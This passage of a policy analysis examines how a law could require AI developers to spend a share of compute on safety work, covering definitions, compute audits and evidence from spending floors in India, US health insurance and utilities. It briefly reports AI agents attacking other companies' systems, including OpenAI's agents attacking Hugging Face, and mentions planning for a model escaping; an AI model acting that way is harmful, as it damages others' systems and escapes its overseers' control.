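| Preference training | Does not count | Disputed | Does not count | Counts if published |
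| Dangerous-capability tests | Counts | Counts | Counts unless the results guide training | Counts if hazardous details can stay secret |
| Content moderation | Does not count | Disputed | Counts | Counts if published |

### A statutory list

If the law lists what counts as safety work, the legislature makes most of the decisions in advance, and a regulator or court settles borderline cases. Developers know what will count before they spend the money, and the regulator doesn't have to determine anyone's motives.

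If the law lists the kinds of research that count as safety work, a company can count research it does for other reasons. For example, a list that includes interpretability would count a team's research into how a model stores facts, even if the purpose was to help the company build a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A list also leaves out kinds of safety work that researchers think of after the law passes. A legislature writing in 2022 would probably not have included the monitoring of large groups of AI agents, which became urgent when agents attacked other companies' systems in 2026. The legislature could let a regulator update the list, but developers would then lobby the regulator over every entry, as American health insurers did over which of their costs count as care.

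Westover and Sheffield's definition works much like a list. It sorts a developer's activities into categories and excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from capabilities work. They designed it for a limit on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit. They reject what they call the simplest robust definition, which would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work, partly because they want companies to use the remaining compute to improve safety. But if the categories proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemption for safety activities.

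A limit on capabilities research can work without a definition of safety work, but a spending floor can't, because the definition determines what the developer must spend money on. Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how a definition treats activities that use hardly any compute. That is reasonable if the floor is a share of compute. But if the floor is a share of revenue, a developer might also count the salaries of a few hundred people whose work uses almost no compute.

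### The purpose of the work

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the safety research it wants to encourage by its goal, which is to make further automation of AI research safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient. This description would cover methods nobody has invented yet. It might also cover research into repairing hospital software faster, which a list of AI safety techniques would probably leave out.

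The problem is that the company describes its own purpose. A developer can truthfully say that it uses preference training both to stop its models from harming people and to sell more subscriptions. The researcher who proposes a project may want to prevent a disaster, while the manager who approves it wants fewer complaints. A regulator would have to read project plans and internal messages to decide which motive mattered more, and staff would soon learn to word them so that their projects counted as safety work.

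A regulator that applies the purpose test strictly could also exclude work that improves safety. If a company protects its model weights only to keep them from rivals, the work would fail the test, even though the same protection keeps the weights from terrorists. Companies would avoid most such exclusions by stating a safety purpose in their project plans, so the test would mainly err by counting too much.

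Tax authorities have a similar problem when they reward companies for research. China's InnoCom programme offered a lower corporate income tax rate to firms whose research and development (R&D) spending exceeded a set share of their sales. After a tax reform in 2008, the share was 6% for firms with the smallest sales, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for the largest. Qualifying firms paid tax at 15% instead of 25%, so a firm just below its threshold could save a lot of money by reporting slightly more R&D.

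In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to examine how many firms reported just enough research to qualify for a lower tax rate, and what happened to the firms' other costs. Reported R&D rose significantly, but part of the rise came from firms relabelling other expenses, including administrative costs, as R&D (Chen and colleagues, 2017). Tax returns don't show which research is real, so the economists built a model in which a firm can do more research, relabel other costs or accept the higher tax rate, and fitted it to the firms' behaviour. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D.

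That is a share of all the R&D that firms reported. If firms relabelled only to get the tax cut, the relabelled share of the increase in reported R&D was higher, because some of the reported research would have happened anyway. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, said the firms were "gaming the system a little bit", according to Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018). The study also provides some support for a spending floor, since it estimates that about three quarters of the reported research was real.

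Under a purpose test, the Chinese figure of a quarter seems more likely to underestimate relabelling by AI developers than to overestimate it. Accountants have much less practice in defining AI safety work than in defining research, and a floor of 25% of compute would require the invented developer to report more than six times as much safety compute as it does now. However, a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to watch, which should make relabelling harder.

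### The effect on capabilities

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify compute as capabilities compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety and regardless of the company's motives. This category includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, training more capable models, and any use of AI inside the company that supports that work. If a spending floor counted only research outside this category, preference training would not qualify, even if the company intended it to make models safer.

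Such a rule would also exclude a lot of valuable safety research. An interpretability team that learns why a model makes dangerous plans may also learn why it makes ineffective ones, and the company can use that second finding to improve the model. A literal reading of "any positive effect" would disqualify the whole project. Larsen and Dean soften the rule by letting non-capabilities research include work with a minimal effect on capabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as minimal. They acknowledge many edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't greatly advance capabilities with the exempt compute.

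Under the proposal, the company would first classify its own work, using both AI systems and people, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company and the auditor would often have to guess whether research will have commercial uses. A study of how models represent goals may have none for two years and then suggest a better way to train models. By then, the company would already have counted the study toward its minimum safety spending for the year it was done.

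The rule also counts some work that has nothing to do with safety. A project can qualify without being useful, because the rule can only establish that it isn't capabilities research. Content moderation qualifies, and so would a huge experiment that produced no useful findings. Larsen and Dean have less reason to worry about this because they mainly want to shift compute away from capabilities research, and a company can't use the chips it wastes to build a more powerful model. But a legislature that wants more safety research would gain very little from that waste.

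Whether misuse classifiers count as safety work can determine whether a company meets a spending floor. In Larsen and Dean's first example of a compute disclosure, a company puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 4% into other research and 4% into misuse classifiers, which they report separately. The company already meets an 8% floor if classifiers count, but has to double its other research if they don't. In the second example, the company has moved compute out of capabilities research. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for classifiers rises from 4% to 11%. Classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers in both examples, presumably because more conversations need more monitoring. If classifiers counted, a company could therefore raise its safety spending by selling more.

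### Publication

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid most of these judgements. Compute would count toward their safety minimum if the company published the code and results, with limited exceptions. An auditor would then mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than predicting its effects. They reason that a company would have little incentive to do capabilities research under this rule, because it would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. Google's experience supports this. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

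But Google did publish it. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google published details in 2022 of how a model's abilities depend on compute, data and design. Companies were evidently willing to give away capabilities research then, perhaps because it attracted good researchers, although they were competing for much less money than they are now.

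A compulsory minimum also weakens the incentive that Lifland and colleagues describe. Once the law requires a developer to spend compute on published work, the developer pays for that compute whichever research it chooses. It might prefer capabilities research that helps its own products more than its rivals', such as a method that works best on its own chips. A developer in third place might willingly publish an advance that everybody could use, if doing so helped it keep up with the leader.

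Lifland and colleagues would guard against this by first setting the minimum at about 5% of compute, a level they would accept even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. They would raise it to perhaps 25% only after adjusting the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Even then, they assume in their modeling that a 25% minimum would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities research. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would depend heavily on how companies responded.

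Publication can also be dangerous. A full description of a misuse classifier would help people find the requests it fails to block, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help thieves. If testers find a series of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, their results are partly a set of instructions. A rule that counted only fully published work would exclude this work or reward companies for releasing information they should keep secret.

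The commercial risk is less alarming but might damage the research more. Safety researchers learn most about a company's best models by working with those models and the code that runs them. If they had to publish everything, the company might make them use older models or simplified copies, and their findings might not apply to the systems people worry about. Lifland and colleagues accept that too much transparency could make the research less useful. They would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, by prior agreement. Companies could also ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capabilities progress was still published.

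That brings back some of the judgement the rule was supposed to remove, since an auditor has to recognise capabilities progress to insist on its publication. Foreign developers, whom an American floor might not bind, could also use the published progress. Lifland and colleagues think it would be better for the United States to make all its AI research public under an international agreement than on its own, so they limit their domestic proposal to safety research.

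They also describe an alternative that would keep the research private. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those gains. This would suit security and misuse classifiers better than publication does, but the auditors would have to judge both the purpose and the effect of the work.

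### Combining a list with publication

The most practical way to define safety work for a spending floor seems to be to count research if it is published, and work that has to stay secret if it is on a short list. The list would include security, misuse classifiers and the hazardous parts of dangerous-capability tests. The law would need to limit how much secret work could count towards the floor, or a developer could meet most of it with classifiers it needs anyway as its sales grow. If the limit were a quarter, the invented developer could count up to $1.9 billion of secret work towards its $7.5 billion and would have to spend the other $5.6 billion on research it published.

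Preference training would still be a problem, because a company could publish its method and then count the cost of training its next product. The law could prevent this by excluding compute used to train any model that the company sells or uses for its own research. The company could still count published experiments on preference training, which are the part that other companies can learn from. It could not count the full cost of applying a safer method to its largest model, even when the method improved safety. That is a real loss, but counting that cost would let a company meet much of the floor with training runs it had already planned.

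## How the spending would be checked

To check a developer's report that it has spent the required 25% of its compute on safety, somebody has to find out what a very large number of chips were doing, and the company would rather keep that private. The most detailed plan is verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a developer regularly reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland made the case for it in early November 2026, and Larsen and Dean published a procedure about a week later. They want it mainly to limit capabilities research. A legislature could use the same procedure to enforce a spending floor, but it would have to guard against different mistakes.

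### From the chips to a published total

The procedure starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips and how many chip-hours each one used. For a research job, Larsen and Dean would also have the company record the owner, chip type, code, data and any other jobs it started. These records let an auditor trace a job back to whoever ordered it, which is useful when AI agents start many jobs themselves. One sample entry shows a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For customer use, the log holds the account, the model and the amount of text, plus the conversation unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

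The company then converts the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. No single conversion ratio is right for every job. Suppose a safety team has 100,000 old chips and a capabilities team has 100,000 new ones. The safety team has 33% of the compute if a new chip counts as two old ones, but 20% if it counts as four, so the choice of ratio decides whether the developer meets a 25% floor. Larsen and Dean would make the company publish its ratios, which would let outsiders redo the calculation. For a legal floor, it would be safer for the regulator to set one table of ratios for all developers.

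Next, the company classifies each job, using whatever definition of safety work the law adopts, and estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use. Larsen and Dean give an example with hypothetical percentages. The last column applies them to the invented developer's $30 billion compute bill.

| Use | Share of compute | Invented developer |
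|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | $5.7 billion |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% | $0.6 billion |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | $1.2 billion |
| Capabilities research | 64% | $19.2 billion |
| Other research | 4% | $1.2 billion |
| Idle | 7% | $2.1 billion |

Larsen and Dean count the 2% as capabilities compute, because the company learns from those conversations how to build a better model. That brings the capabilities share to 66%, or $19.8 billion.

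A floor of 25% is $7.5 billion if the base includes idle chips and about $7 billion if it doesn't. There are reasonable arguments for either choice. Nobody can do safety research on a broken chip, which is a reason to leave idle chips out, but a developer allowed to leave them out has a reason to call more of its chips idle.

The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the research that the company says does not advance capabilities. Larsen and Dean propose drawing the sample in proportion to compute, so that larger projects are more likely to appear. In 30 draws, a project that used a tenth of the compute in that category would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once,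 and one that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance.

Suppose a quarter of the developer's reported safety compute was really capabilities research, about the share of reported R&D that Chen and colleagues estimated Chinese firms had relabelled. The chance that a sample of 30 projects would contain none of it is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. The sample would almost certainly reveal some relabelling, but it would give a poor estimate of the amount. On average it would contain seven or eight relabelled projects, and anything from three to twelve would be unsurprising. A year of fortnightly reports would give 780 draws and narrow the estimate to within about three percentage points. These figures assume that readers can recognise relabelled research from the company's own description, which is optimistic. An auditor who can open the code would recognise it more reliably.

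How carefully a company prepares the report depends partly on where it has to publish it. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to a document with more severe legal consequences, such as the company's financial disclosures. David Woodcock, the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in October 2026 that the agency would act when companies' AI disclosures fell short, according to the law firm Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026). But he was talking about protecting investors, and a developer could exaggerate its safety research without misleading investors about its profits. Larsen and Dean still expect such a requirement to make companies check themselves, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

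### What the auditor can establish

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute.

A limit on capabilities research can fail badly on either task, but a floor on safety spending depends much more on the first, classification. If the invented developer reports $1 billion of capabilities research as safety work, it closes $1 billion of its shortfall. If it leaves $1 billion of compute out of its accounts, the safety spending required by a 25% floor falls by only $250 million. An auditor checking a floor should therefore put most of its effort into classification, which is unfortunately the task that depends most on judgement.

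According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is possible now or in the near future to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and running models. That division would do little to help enforce a minimum for safety spending, since safety and capabilities researchers both train and run models. More ambitious tools would confirm what a chip is doing without relying on the developer's word, but David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that they aren't ready to deploy. For now, an auditor has to work from the developer's records and talk to its staff.

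The auditor can examine some jobs more closely than others. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. To check a safety spending floor, the auditor could start with the largest jobs that the company calls safety work and sample the rest.

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. Executives might deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives. A company under pressure can also gradually come to favour the more convenient label in borderline cases, without anyone lying. A spending floor would create similar pressure. The invented developer would have to move $6.3 billion of compute a year, and it could avoid moving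 some of that by labelling its work generously.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit error to about 6% even under significant pressure. They don't say in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. It is most likely the company's total compute, since every other figure in the disclosure is a percentage of that. For the invented developer, 6% of total compute is $1.8 billion. The error would be about $1.2 billion if they meant 6% of capabilities compute, or $450 million if they meant 6% of the safety compute reported under a 25% floor.

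The 6% error is most likely a share of total compute, which would make it $1.8 billion, more than the $1.2 billion of compute that the developer now puts into safety. An auditor who found that safety received 4% could not rule out 10%, or nothing. A developer that reported 25% might have given safety only 19%. The regulator could demand a reported 31% to be confident of 25%, which would cost an honest developer another $1.8 billion, or it could act only against reports below 19% and leave some cheating unpunished. If the 6% is a share of total compute or of capabilities compute, a high floor is easier to check than a low one, because the same error is a smaller part of it. If it is a share of the reported safety compute, the error grows with the floor and this advantage disappears.

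Larsen and Dean also say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal, so the 6% is better treated as a target than a measurement. A legislature could ask for a trial before fixing a rate. A developer might run the procedure for six months while a second auditor independently classified a sample of the same jobs. How often the two auditors disagreed would at least show how much of the error came from judgement.

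Lifland and colleagues suggest relying on whistleblowers as a cheaper safeguard. They think interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though they would still prefer auditors with extensive access. Whistleblowers are better at exposing a plan to deceive than a gradual loosening of what counts as safety work, because a researcher who honestly believes that a borderline project is safety work would see nothing to report.

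An auditor with full access to the records still has to read them. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research non-profit METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. METR used AI to read this material, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was left unsure whether the AI had read it correctly. Spending that much every two weeks would cost about $10 million a year, which is tiny compared with a $30 billion compute bill. Independence was the harder problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the AI use and that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how fast it could process text. A law would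 need to entitle the auditor to that capacity, because otherwise the company being audited could control how quickly the audit proceeds.

### Checking money and staff time

Money is easier to audit than compute because the recipient of a payment also records it. If a developer pays a university laboratory $5 million for safety research, the university's accounts show the same $5 million. If the developer moves chips from one team to another, no outsider has a matching record. A cloud provider's bill can confirm how much compute the developer rented, but not what the developer used it for.

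Some safety work also uses almost no compute. Biologists design tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, security staff control who can enter a data centre, and others plan what to do if a model escapes. Suppose the invented developer employs 400 such people at $1 million each, including overheads. The $400 million spent on them would cover half of a floor of 2% of revenue, but none of a floor of 25% of compute. Under a compute floor, the developer might replace a useful expert with a less useful experiment, because only the experiment would count towards the floor.

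Payroll records show who works for the company, but not how they spend their time. Time sheets can show this, though people often fill them in from memory and soon learn which heading their employer prefers. Time sheets work best for people who do one job, such as a biologist who only designs tests. It is harder to count the time of an engineer who spends the morning on security and the afternoon making a product faster.

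A floor measured in money also needs a price for compute. If safety researchers use 500 million chip-hours, that compute counts as $1 billion at $2 an hour and $1.5 billion at $3. A developer that owns its chips has no rental invoice showing a price, so the law would have to specify whether to count what the chips cost the company or what it would pay to rent them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for hard-to-game ways to count the cost and compute of developing a model without discouraging companies from managing risk. If a rule applies only to models above a certain cost, counting safety tests towards that cost can discourage a company from running them. Under a spending floor, the same company would want every test to count, and might split or repeat tests to raise the total. Accounting rules written for one purpose could therefore work badly for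 the other.

Financial auditing also involves judgement, and its way of disclosing that judgement would suit compute reports. Auditors of American public companies publish notes on "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that were especially hard to judge. In *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, Usvyatsky (2026) praises a note by the accounting firm EY on a venture that is building a data centre for Meta in Louisiana. EY had to judge whether the venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet, which depended on contracts that EY could read but investors could not. A compute auditor could write a similar note about the largest project whose classification was in doubt, explaining why it accepted the company's label. But Usvyatsky also complains that EY left out the details on which its judgement depended, and a developer with trade secrets would presumably ask its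 auditor to do the same.

### Who could do the audit

Two recent California laws could supply the auditors. According to Random Lengths News, Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The state is to certify verifiers under SB 813 by 2028, according to Stan. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to move faster on both laws, but a spending floor that took effect in 2027 might still have no certified organisation to check it.

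Both laws deal with who may audit and to what standard, not with whether a developer must open its compute records. Illinois's SB 315 does require an audit, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes as an assessment of whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The auditor needs the records that show whether the developer kept its promises, but if the framework doesn't cover how much compute goes to safety, there is no spending promise to check.

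If a developer put its compute disclosure into its framework, as Larsen and Dean recommend for SB 53, the Illinois auditor would have a number to verify. A legislature could require every framework to state the share of compute that goes to safety. That would be a much smaller change to the law than a new system of audits, and it would work even before anyone had agreed on a minimum.

The federal proposal would give auditors a broader task. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations. Frontier developers would have to retain one of these organisations for regular audits. It would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and, if they weren't, say what the company should do differently. An auditor could therefore conclude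 that a developer was spending too little on safety, even if the law set no minimum. According to Transformer, the June draft gave auditors no power to make a company follow their advice, but an aide to Trahan said the bill the two representatives introduced would.

The safety provisions are in the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

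None of the four measures appears to require an auditor to check a developer's total spending on safety. The developer would probably pay for the audit in each case. The federal draft has the developer hire the auditor, and California officials evidently expect the same, since they recommend a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but an auditor with only three or four possible clients is under pressure to keep each one. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

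OpenAI's voluntary agreements show how much access a developer might accept. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question researchers. An auditor with that access could learn a lot about what a project was for. But the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards, and don't cover how OpenAI divides its compute.

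One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. A compute audit could use the same rule. Another term would cause more trouble in an audit, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. In a dispute over whether a project was really safety work, what the researchers said about it might be the best evidence.

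### Earmarked money at utilities

Regulators have a longer record of trying to find out whether gas and water companies spent safety money on safety. In September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets PG&E's prices, had Overland Consulting examine the company's gas spending. Overland found that over more than a decade, PG&E had spent at least $100 million less on its gas transmission system than the commission had allowed for. Over roughly the same period, the company's gas transmission revenue was about $430 million more than it needed to earn its permitted profit.

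Federal investigators traced the explosion to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 and to PG&E's failure to find the defect in the decades that followed. The audit didn't show that the missing money caused it. PG&E also hadn't necessarily broken a rule by spending less. Regulators set a utility's prices from a forecast of its costs, and the utility can usually move money between purposes as its needs change. PG&E was therefore largely free to spend less than its customers had paid for.

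One remedy is what regulators call a one-way balancing account. The utility records what customers have paid for a stated purpose and what it has spent on that purpose. It returns any surplus to customers, and its shareholders bear the cost of any overspending. This removes the profit from underspending, but it is no evidence that the work was done well. It also gives the utility little reason to do the work cheaply, because any savings would go back to customers.

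Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, ties the money to completed work instead. In its price controls for 2025 to 2030, many of the larger allowances come with a stated output, such as a number of sewage overflows to improve. Suppose a company receives £100 million to improve 50 overflows and improves 40. At a flat rate per overflow, it returns £20 million to customers, whatever it spent. The regulator mostly has to count overflows, which is easier than judging invoices.

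Safety research is harder to count. A developer that promised a certain number of tests or papers could meet the target by making each one smaller. Ofwat's method would suit work with a definite end, such as repairing security flaws in software that hospitals use or building a test that other developers can run. For open-ended research, the regulator would have to check the inputs instead.

A one-way account would also need changing, because an AI developer's customers haven't paid a regulated price that includes an allowance for safety, so there is nobody obvious to refund. The law could instead send the unspent money to an outside fund or add it to the next year's requirement. Adding it to the next year's requirement would help a developer whose data centre opened late, but it would be a weak penalty for a fast-growing company. If the invented developer fell $1 billion short of its $7.5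 billion floor, it would owe an extra 13% of that floor. If its compute bill then doubled, the floor would double too, and the same $1 billion would be less than 7% of it. The law could prevent this by carrying the shortfall forward as a share of the compute bill instead of a fixed sum.

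## What spending floors did in other industries

An audit can show that a company spent the required money on safety, but not whether it would have spent the money anyway or whether anyone is safer as a result. Other industries provide some evidence on both questions. Governments have imposed spending floors on insurers, builders, banks and large Indian companies, and lawyers have written them into settlements.

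That evidence is easy to misread because a floor can have three effects that don't always occur together. Companies may report more spending under the required heading. Some of that spending may be additional, meaning it would not have happened without the law. And the harm the law targets may fall. Suppose the invented developer raises its reported safety compute from $1.2 billion to $7.5 billion to meet a floor of 25%. If $1.9 billion of the increase is relabelled capabilities research, and the developer would have added $1 billion of safety work without the law, the additional spending is $3.4 billion, and the research it funds might still discover nothing useful.

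| Rule | Reported spending | Additional spending | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2% of profit | Rose | Probably rose, though the highest spenders cut back | No evidence |
| US health insurers' 80% or 85% of premiums | Rose | Rose, perhaps partly through higher prices | No evidence |
| Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme | Clients paid for safety items | Unknown | Accidents fell, but about as fast across the whole industry |
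| South Korea's construction safety money | The law requires it | Unknown | No convincing evidence |
| South Korea's 5-5-7 rule for banks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Equifax and Boeing settlements | Fixed sums | Unknown | Too early or unknown |

### India's 2% rule

In 2013 India became the first country to require companies to spend part of their profits on social causes or explain why they hadn't. The original law covered any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), or with large sales or net worth. A covered company had to spend at least 2% of its average pre-tax profit over the previous three years. The eligible causes ranged from schools and clinics to the arts, but spending in the normal course of business did not count. A company that neither spent the money nor gave a reason faced a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150), plus 1,000 rupees for each further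 day.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) examined the rule's first year, which ended in March 2015. It followed nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 and compared those above the thresholds with those below. The chance that a covered company reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees per covered company, or 9% of the typical earlier spending among companies that already reported it.

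Some of that rise may reflect new reporting rather than new spending. Most companies did not have to disclose their social spending before 2015, and the study counted undisclosed spending as zero. A company that had paid for a village school for years but first reported it in 2015 would appear to have started spending that year. But when Dharmapala and Khanna used only the years in which companies had given a figure, the estimated increase was larger, at 9.7 million rupees.

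Share prices also suggest that the spending was real. When the government first announced the rule in August 2010, in a stricter form that didn't let companies explain instead of spending, shares of companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3% relative to those just below it. Giving away 2% of profit every year should reduce a company's value by about 2%, so investors seem to have expected companies to bear the full cost plus some paperwork. But the result is only borderline statistically significant, and it reflects what investors expected rather than what companies later did.

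The most relevant finding for AI concerns companies that already spent more than the law required. India's securities regulator had made the 100 largest companies disclose their social spending a year early, so Dharmapala and Khanna had reliable figures for 55 of them from before and after the rule.

| Spending before the rule | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
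|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

The low spenders increased their spending by 8.5 billion rupees and the high spenders cut theirs by 3.4 billion, offsetting 40% of the increase. Total spending still rose by about 16%.

The rule is the most likely cause of this pattern. Companies that spend an unusually large amount one year often spend less the next even without a law, but that effect would have moved companies towards the average, which was a little over 1% of profit. Instead, companies that had been spending between 1% and 2% raised their share too, and in 2015 a large cluster of companies appeared at almost exactly 2%. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only ten high spenders and the study had no large companies outside the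 law to compare them with.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found the same thing with more companies and more years. Tantri's (2023) summary, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, reports that companies that had spent more than 2% cut their social spending from 10.8% of profit to 3.6%. The law can't have caused all of that fall, because high spenders too small for the law to cover also cut back sharply. Compared with them, the covered companies' spending fell by about 30%.

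Accounts of the same research disagree about whether the rule raised or reduced total social spending. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) states that it reduced the total, while Tantri reports an 82% rise. Columbia supports its claim with a 33% fall among the former high spenders, but the total could have risen despite that fall. Tantri's account also fits Dharmapala and Khanna's, so the total probably did rise. It is unclear how much of the 82% was new spending caused by the law, because disclosure became compulsory during the period and Tantri's summary doesn't separate the law's effect from growth in profits.

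Some companies spent less under a law that demanded more spending. Rajgopal and Tantri think this happened because voluntary spending had signaled to customers and investors that a company was virtuous and made good products. Once everyone had to spend, spending no longer set any company apart. Columbia Business School quotes a senior executive of a large Indian conglomerate as saying that charitable giving used to build the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance." The former high spenders raised their advertising by about a quarter, apparently to replace the lost signal. Dharmapala and Khanna also suggest a simpler explanation, that companies took the law's 2% as the right amount.

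Some AI developers also use their safety work to attract customers and staff, and they could spend less on it for that purpose if the law made every rival do the same. But safety work also keeps a developer's products from misbehaving, whereas an Indian cement company gets no comparable benefit from funding a school. Developers would still have that reason to spend under the law, so their cuts would probably be smaller than those of Indian companies.

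The level of the floor also matters, because companies can cut back to a floor only if they already spend more than it requires. The risk therefore comes from low floors, which are the ones a legislature could pass most easily. Anthropic seems to put about 4% of its compute bill into safety work, so a floor of 25% of compute would leave it no room to cut. A floor of 2% of revenue would let the invented developer cut its safety compute from $1.2 billion to $0.8 billion. India's ten large high spenders moved about 70% of the way from their old share down to 2%. If the developer did the same, its safety compute would fall by nearly $300 million.

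A different problem with a high floor is that companies may struggle to find good uses for the money quickly, which also appeared in India. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third spent the full 2% in the first year. Nearly all the rest gave reasons instead, often that the rule was new and that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time. A developer that had to do six times as much safety work would have the same difficulty, which is a reason to phase in a high rate over several years.

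Neither study measured whether the spending did any good. Dharmapala and Khanna say their results on company value measure the spending's value to the company, not to society.

### American health insurers

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical claims and on improving the quality of care, or 85% for policies sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. The rest of the premiums can go to administration and profit. Refunds came to more than $1 billion for the first year and another $1.8 billion over the next four.

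Congress hoped the rule would lower premiums. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested whether it did, using insurers' accounts for each state from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average share before the rule was below the threshold with insurers that already complied or that the rule did not bind, such as non-profits.

The clearest results come from policies people buy themselves. Insurers that had been below the threshold raised the share they spent on care by 7.3 percentage points, close to their average shortfall of about 8. They did this mainly by paying out more. Their claims per customer averaged about 7% more over three years than earlier trends and other insurers' experience would predict, and about 11% more in the third year. Premiums may have dipped in the first year, but by the third they were roughly where they would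 have been without the rule. For policies bought through employers, claims rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise.

For insurers below the threshold, raising claims was a more profitable way to comply than cutting premiums, because the rule limits the share of premiums an insurer can keep rather than the dollar amount. Before the rule, these insurers collected an average of $2,329 a year per customer and paid out $1,645, or 71%. An insurer with those averages could reach 80% by cutting its premium to $2,056, which would leave it $411 for administration and profit. If it instead kept the premium and raised claims to $1,863, it would have $466 left.

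The rule also removes the reward for saving money. If an insurer below the threshold spends $1 checking hospital bills and saves $3 in claims, it has to refund the $3 and is left $1 worse off. Cicala and colleagues found some evidence that the affected insurers cut their administrative spending, though the data on this begin only in 2010.

Other parts of the health reform took effect at about the same time, including a requirement that insurers let parents keep children on their policies until age 26. Cicala and colleagues checked whether new customers could explain the higher claims. Even if enrolment had grown by 20%, the most their data allowed, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than existing customers, and young adults generally cost less.

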